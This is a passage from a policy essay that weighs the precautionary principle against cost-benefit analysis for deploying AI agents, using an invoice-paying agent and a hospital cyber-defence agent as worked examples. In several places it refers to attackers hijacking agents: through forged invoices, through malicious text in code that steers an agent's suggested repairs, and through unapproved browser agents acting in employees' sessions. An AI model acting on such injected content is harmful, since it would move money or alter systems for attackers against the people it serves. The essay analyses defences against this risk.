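The presumption is related to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a serious threat before they have full proof of it. Sunstein accepts the weak form, which holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. He rejects the strong form, which he defines as requiring regulation whenever a risk is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

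Sunstein's main objection is that every option carries risks. A slow approval process protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients suffer while they wait for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A principle that forbids creating risks would forbid both the drug and the delay, so it gives no guidance. He thinks it seems to give guidance because people focus on one danger and ignore the rest. They also feel losses more strongly than benefits they never received.

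People are more likely to write about and remember a forged invoice that fooled an agent than the hours clerks spent typing in invoices because the agent had not yet been approved.

Sachs replies that Sunstein chose an extreme definition. Sachs's version applies only to serious threats, and it requires the party that wants to go ahead to show that the risk is acceptable, not zero. Regulators can use warnings or partial restrictions as well as bans. They can also keep cost-benefit analysis and make the applicant do it. Under this version, the vendor of an invoice agent would have to fill in the table above and defend its numbers.

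He also points out that the strong principle already operates in American law. Since 1962, drug companies have had to get approval before selling a new drug, and the country still built the world's most innovative pharmaceutical industry. That is good evidence that a strict default need not stop innovation. It does not show that few useful drugs were lost, because nobody can count the drugs that companies decided not to develop. Agents also change within months, so a review as long as a drug trial would often finish after the vendor had replaced the model.

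#### Applying the rule to itself

Steel answers the charge of incoherence more precisely, with two checks that he thinks a precaution has to pass. Consistency requires that the rule used to justify the precaution not also forbid it. Efficiency requires choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass the first check.

Suppose a company's rule is to avoid any step that could plausibly cost it £500,000 until it has evidence that the step is safe. Letting the accounts-payable agent pay without controls could cost £600,000, so the rule forbids it. Withholding that power costs £4,000 a month, so the rule allows this precaution. If a payment system that rejects unconfirmed accounts and a ban on the agent would both prevent the loss, the payment system is the more efficient choice.

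Cyber defence is a harder case. A hospital might face a 10% yearly chance of an attack costing £4 million, and an agent might be able to halve that chance by finding and repairing weaknesses. Waiting six months for evidence would then cost the hospital £100,000 on average, and could plausibly cost the full £4 million. The rule would therefore forbid the delay as well as the deployment.

The AI Now Institute advises against any use of agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. It responds to concerns about harm from delay by arguing that the defending agent may itself let the attacker in, as its researchers showed with agents that check untrusted code. This risk is serious because an agent that can repair a hospital's systems can also damage them. But the demonstration does not establish that hospitals would be safer without such agents, since attacks will continue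 while defenders gather evidence.

A narrower precaution does better than a ban on both of Steel's checks. The agent could examine a copy of the hospital's software on an isolated machine, without credentials, and staff could apply the repairs it suggests. The hospital would lose some speed but get much of the benefit immediately. Staff would have to review each repair first, because malicious text in the code could influence what the agent recommends.

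Sunstein favours matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with weak evidence justifying more research and stronger evidence justifying disclosure or controls. There is already strong evidence that attackers can hijack covered agents, but only weak evidence about how much money this will cost ordinary companies. This supports limiting the most dangerous powers, but not keeping all covered agents out of use.

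#### Restrictions that spread

A restriction can also affect people it was not aimed at. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes an order that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from 12 June. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 30 June, while Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations.

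The government was worried about people misusing the models to find software flaws, so the episode provides little evidence about hijacked agents. It does show the downside of restricting a whole model when the concern is narrower. A company that withholds one login from one agent takes nothing away from other customers.

### Paperwork and the advantage of size

Critics of the presumption can reasonably fear that companies will produce documents instead of improving security. Sachs admits that permit systems can be burdensome and prone to favouritism, and that a badly funded review may be only a "fig leaf". He cites the weak official oversight of offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

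When an assurance case is only paperwork, its cost (C) stays high while the share of the loss it prevents (s) falls towards zero. If the accounts-payable agent's assurance case prevented only 5% of the loss, the company would spend £42,000 a year to save £6,000. The company might also trust the agent with more money because it had a signed certificate.

The best protection is to demand evidence that could turn out to be unfavourable. A report that the vendor follows good practice will nearly always be favourable. A test that sends forged invoices to the finished system may expose a failure, and the assessor can repeat it cheaply. If a requirement has never led a company to deny an agent a power, lower a limit or fix a flaw, the company should ask whether the requirement is worth its cost.

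Large companies can afford these costs more easily than small ones. A £30,000 case costs £6 per customer for a vendor with 5,000 customers, but £1,500 for a vendor with 20. Established companies might therefore support demanding rules to keep rivals out. Sunstein suspects that European farmers had a similar motive when they invoked precaution against American competitors who grew genetically modified crops.

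Open-source developers have less to fear if the burden falls on whoever deploys the agent. The company that gives the program a payment login would then owe the assurance case, not the volunteer who published the code for free. But that company may still choose a commercial product because it comes with a finished assurance case, so the volunteer could lose users even with no legal duty.

Public buyers could reduce the disadvantage for small developers by publishing reusable tests and paying for assessments of widely used open-source components. Small developers can also rely more on design than on expensive attack testing. But design helps only where a simple control exists, so small developers of general-purpose assistants would still be at a disadvantage.

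### What if staff use unapproved agents?

In December 2025 the technology research firm Gartner told security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (reported by the technology site Thurrott in *Gartner: All AI Browsers Should be Blocked for Foreseeable Future*). Malik replied that blanket bans are rarely sustainable. Neither side has much evidence, because few organisations seem to have published what happened after they blocked these browsers or allowed them again.

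The danger is that employees will install their own tools and hide them. In *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line*, Michael Leland (2026) warns that such "shadow AI" makes it even harder for security teams to know which tools their companies are running. His employer, Island, sells a browser for businesses, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. But the concern is plausible, because an unapproved browser agent can act through an employee's logged-in session without anyone having assessed it, and perhaps without any log of what it did.

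If enough employees did this, the requirement could increase losses, which would make s negative. A company can reduce the temptation by approving a limited agent quickly. A clerk who already has a tool that reads invoices and drafts payments has less reason to install another. The company should also enforce the most important limits in the payment system, which can reject a payment to an unconfirmed account whether the request comes from an approved agent, a secret one or a person.

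To stop an unapproved agent from copying customers' data out of an employee's browser, the company needs to control what employees can install or what their accounts can reach. Stronger controls on the payment system would not prevent the copying, and a policy document will do little.

### A rule that covers nearly everything

Gartner's advice was also hard to carry out because it defined an AI browser broadly, as one with an AI sidebar and the ability to act on websites for the user. *Gartner: All AI Browsers Should be Blocked* notes that this definition included Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) argues that Slack, Zoom and many other office products already contained agents, and that a company cannot realistically ban all of them.

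Companies may not know when a product becomes an agent. Dave Gerry, chief executive of the security company Bugcrowd, complained in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* that approved business tools had "magically got AI turned on". He said companies now had a backlog of products they no longer approved.

A definition that covers nearly every useful agent cannot separate safe products from dangerous ones, so the separation has to rest on evidence. Drug law likewise covers every new drug and still distinguishes the drugs that pass from those that fail. Such wide coverage would be a fatal flaw in a permanent ban, but in a rebuttable presumption the problem is mainly the added burden.

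The default could be expensive. A company with 200 agent products would spend £6 million if each needed a £30,000 case. If only 20 of them could move money, expose a whole database or do comparable damage, full cases for those would cost £600,000. A £200 settings check for each of the others would add £36,000. The check would confirm that the product lacks these dangerous powers and detect when an update adds one.

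This sorting takes judgement, and some of the 180 products will turn out to be more dangerous than they looked. Sorting is still better than giving all 200 the same shallow review, as a company with a fixed budget would probably do.

### People and older software fail too

Requiring proof that an agent is secure, but not that the person or system it would replace is, could keep the less secure option in place. The agent may replace a clerk who also falls for forged invoices, or an old system that attackers can enter with stolen passwords. Attacks that misused people's accounts or logins made up 60% of the incidents that Cisco's response team handled in 2024, according to Axios.

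The test should therefore compare the agent with whatever would do the job in the meantime. Without controls, the accounts-payable agent in the table would lose an average of £120,000 a year. If clerks already lose £30,000 a year to forged invoices, switching to the agent adds £90,000 in annual losses. If a better agent would lose only £10,000 a year, each month of delay in deploying it costs the company about £1,700 in avoidable fraud, and the clerks still have to spend time on the work.

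Vendors could also rebut the presumption by sending the same forged and genuine invoices to the agent and to experienced clerks, under normal working conditions, and comparing how much money each would have lost. A buyer could reasonably approve an imperfect agent that did clearly better than the people it would replace.

Even with the same error rate, an agent could do more damage than a clerk, because a successful attack spreads more easily among agents than among clerks. An agent can also make hundreds of payments before anyone notices the first mistake. The comparison should count the largest loss as well as the average, and the agent should have payment limits even if it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks.
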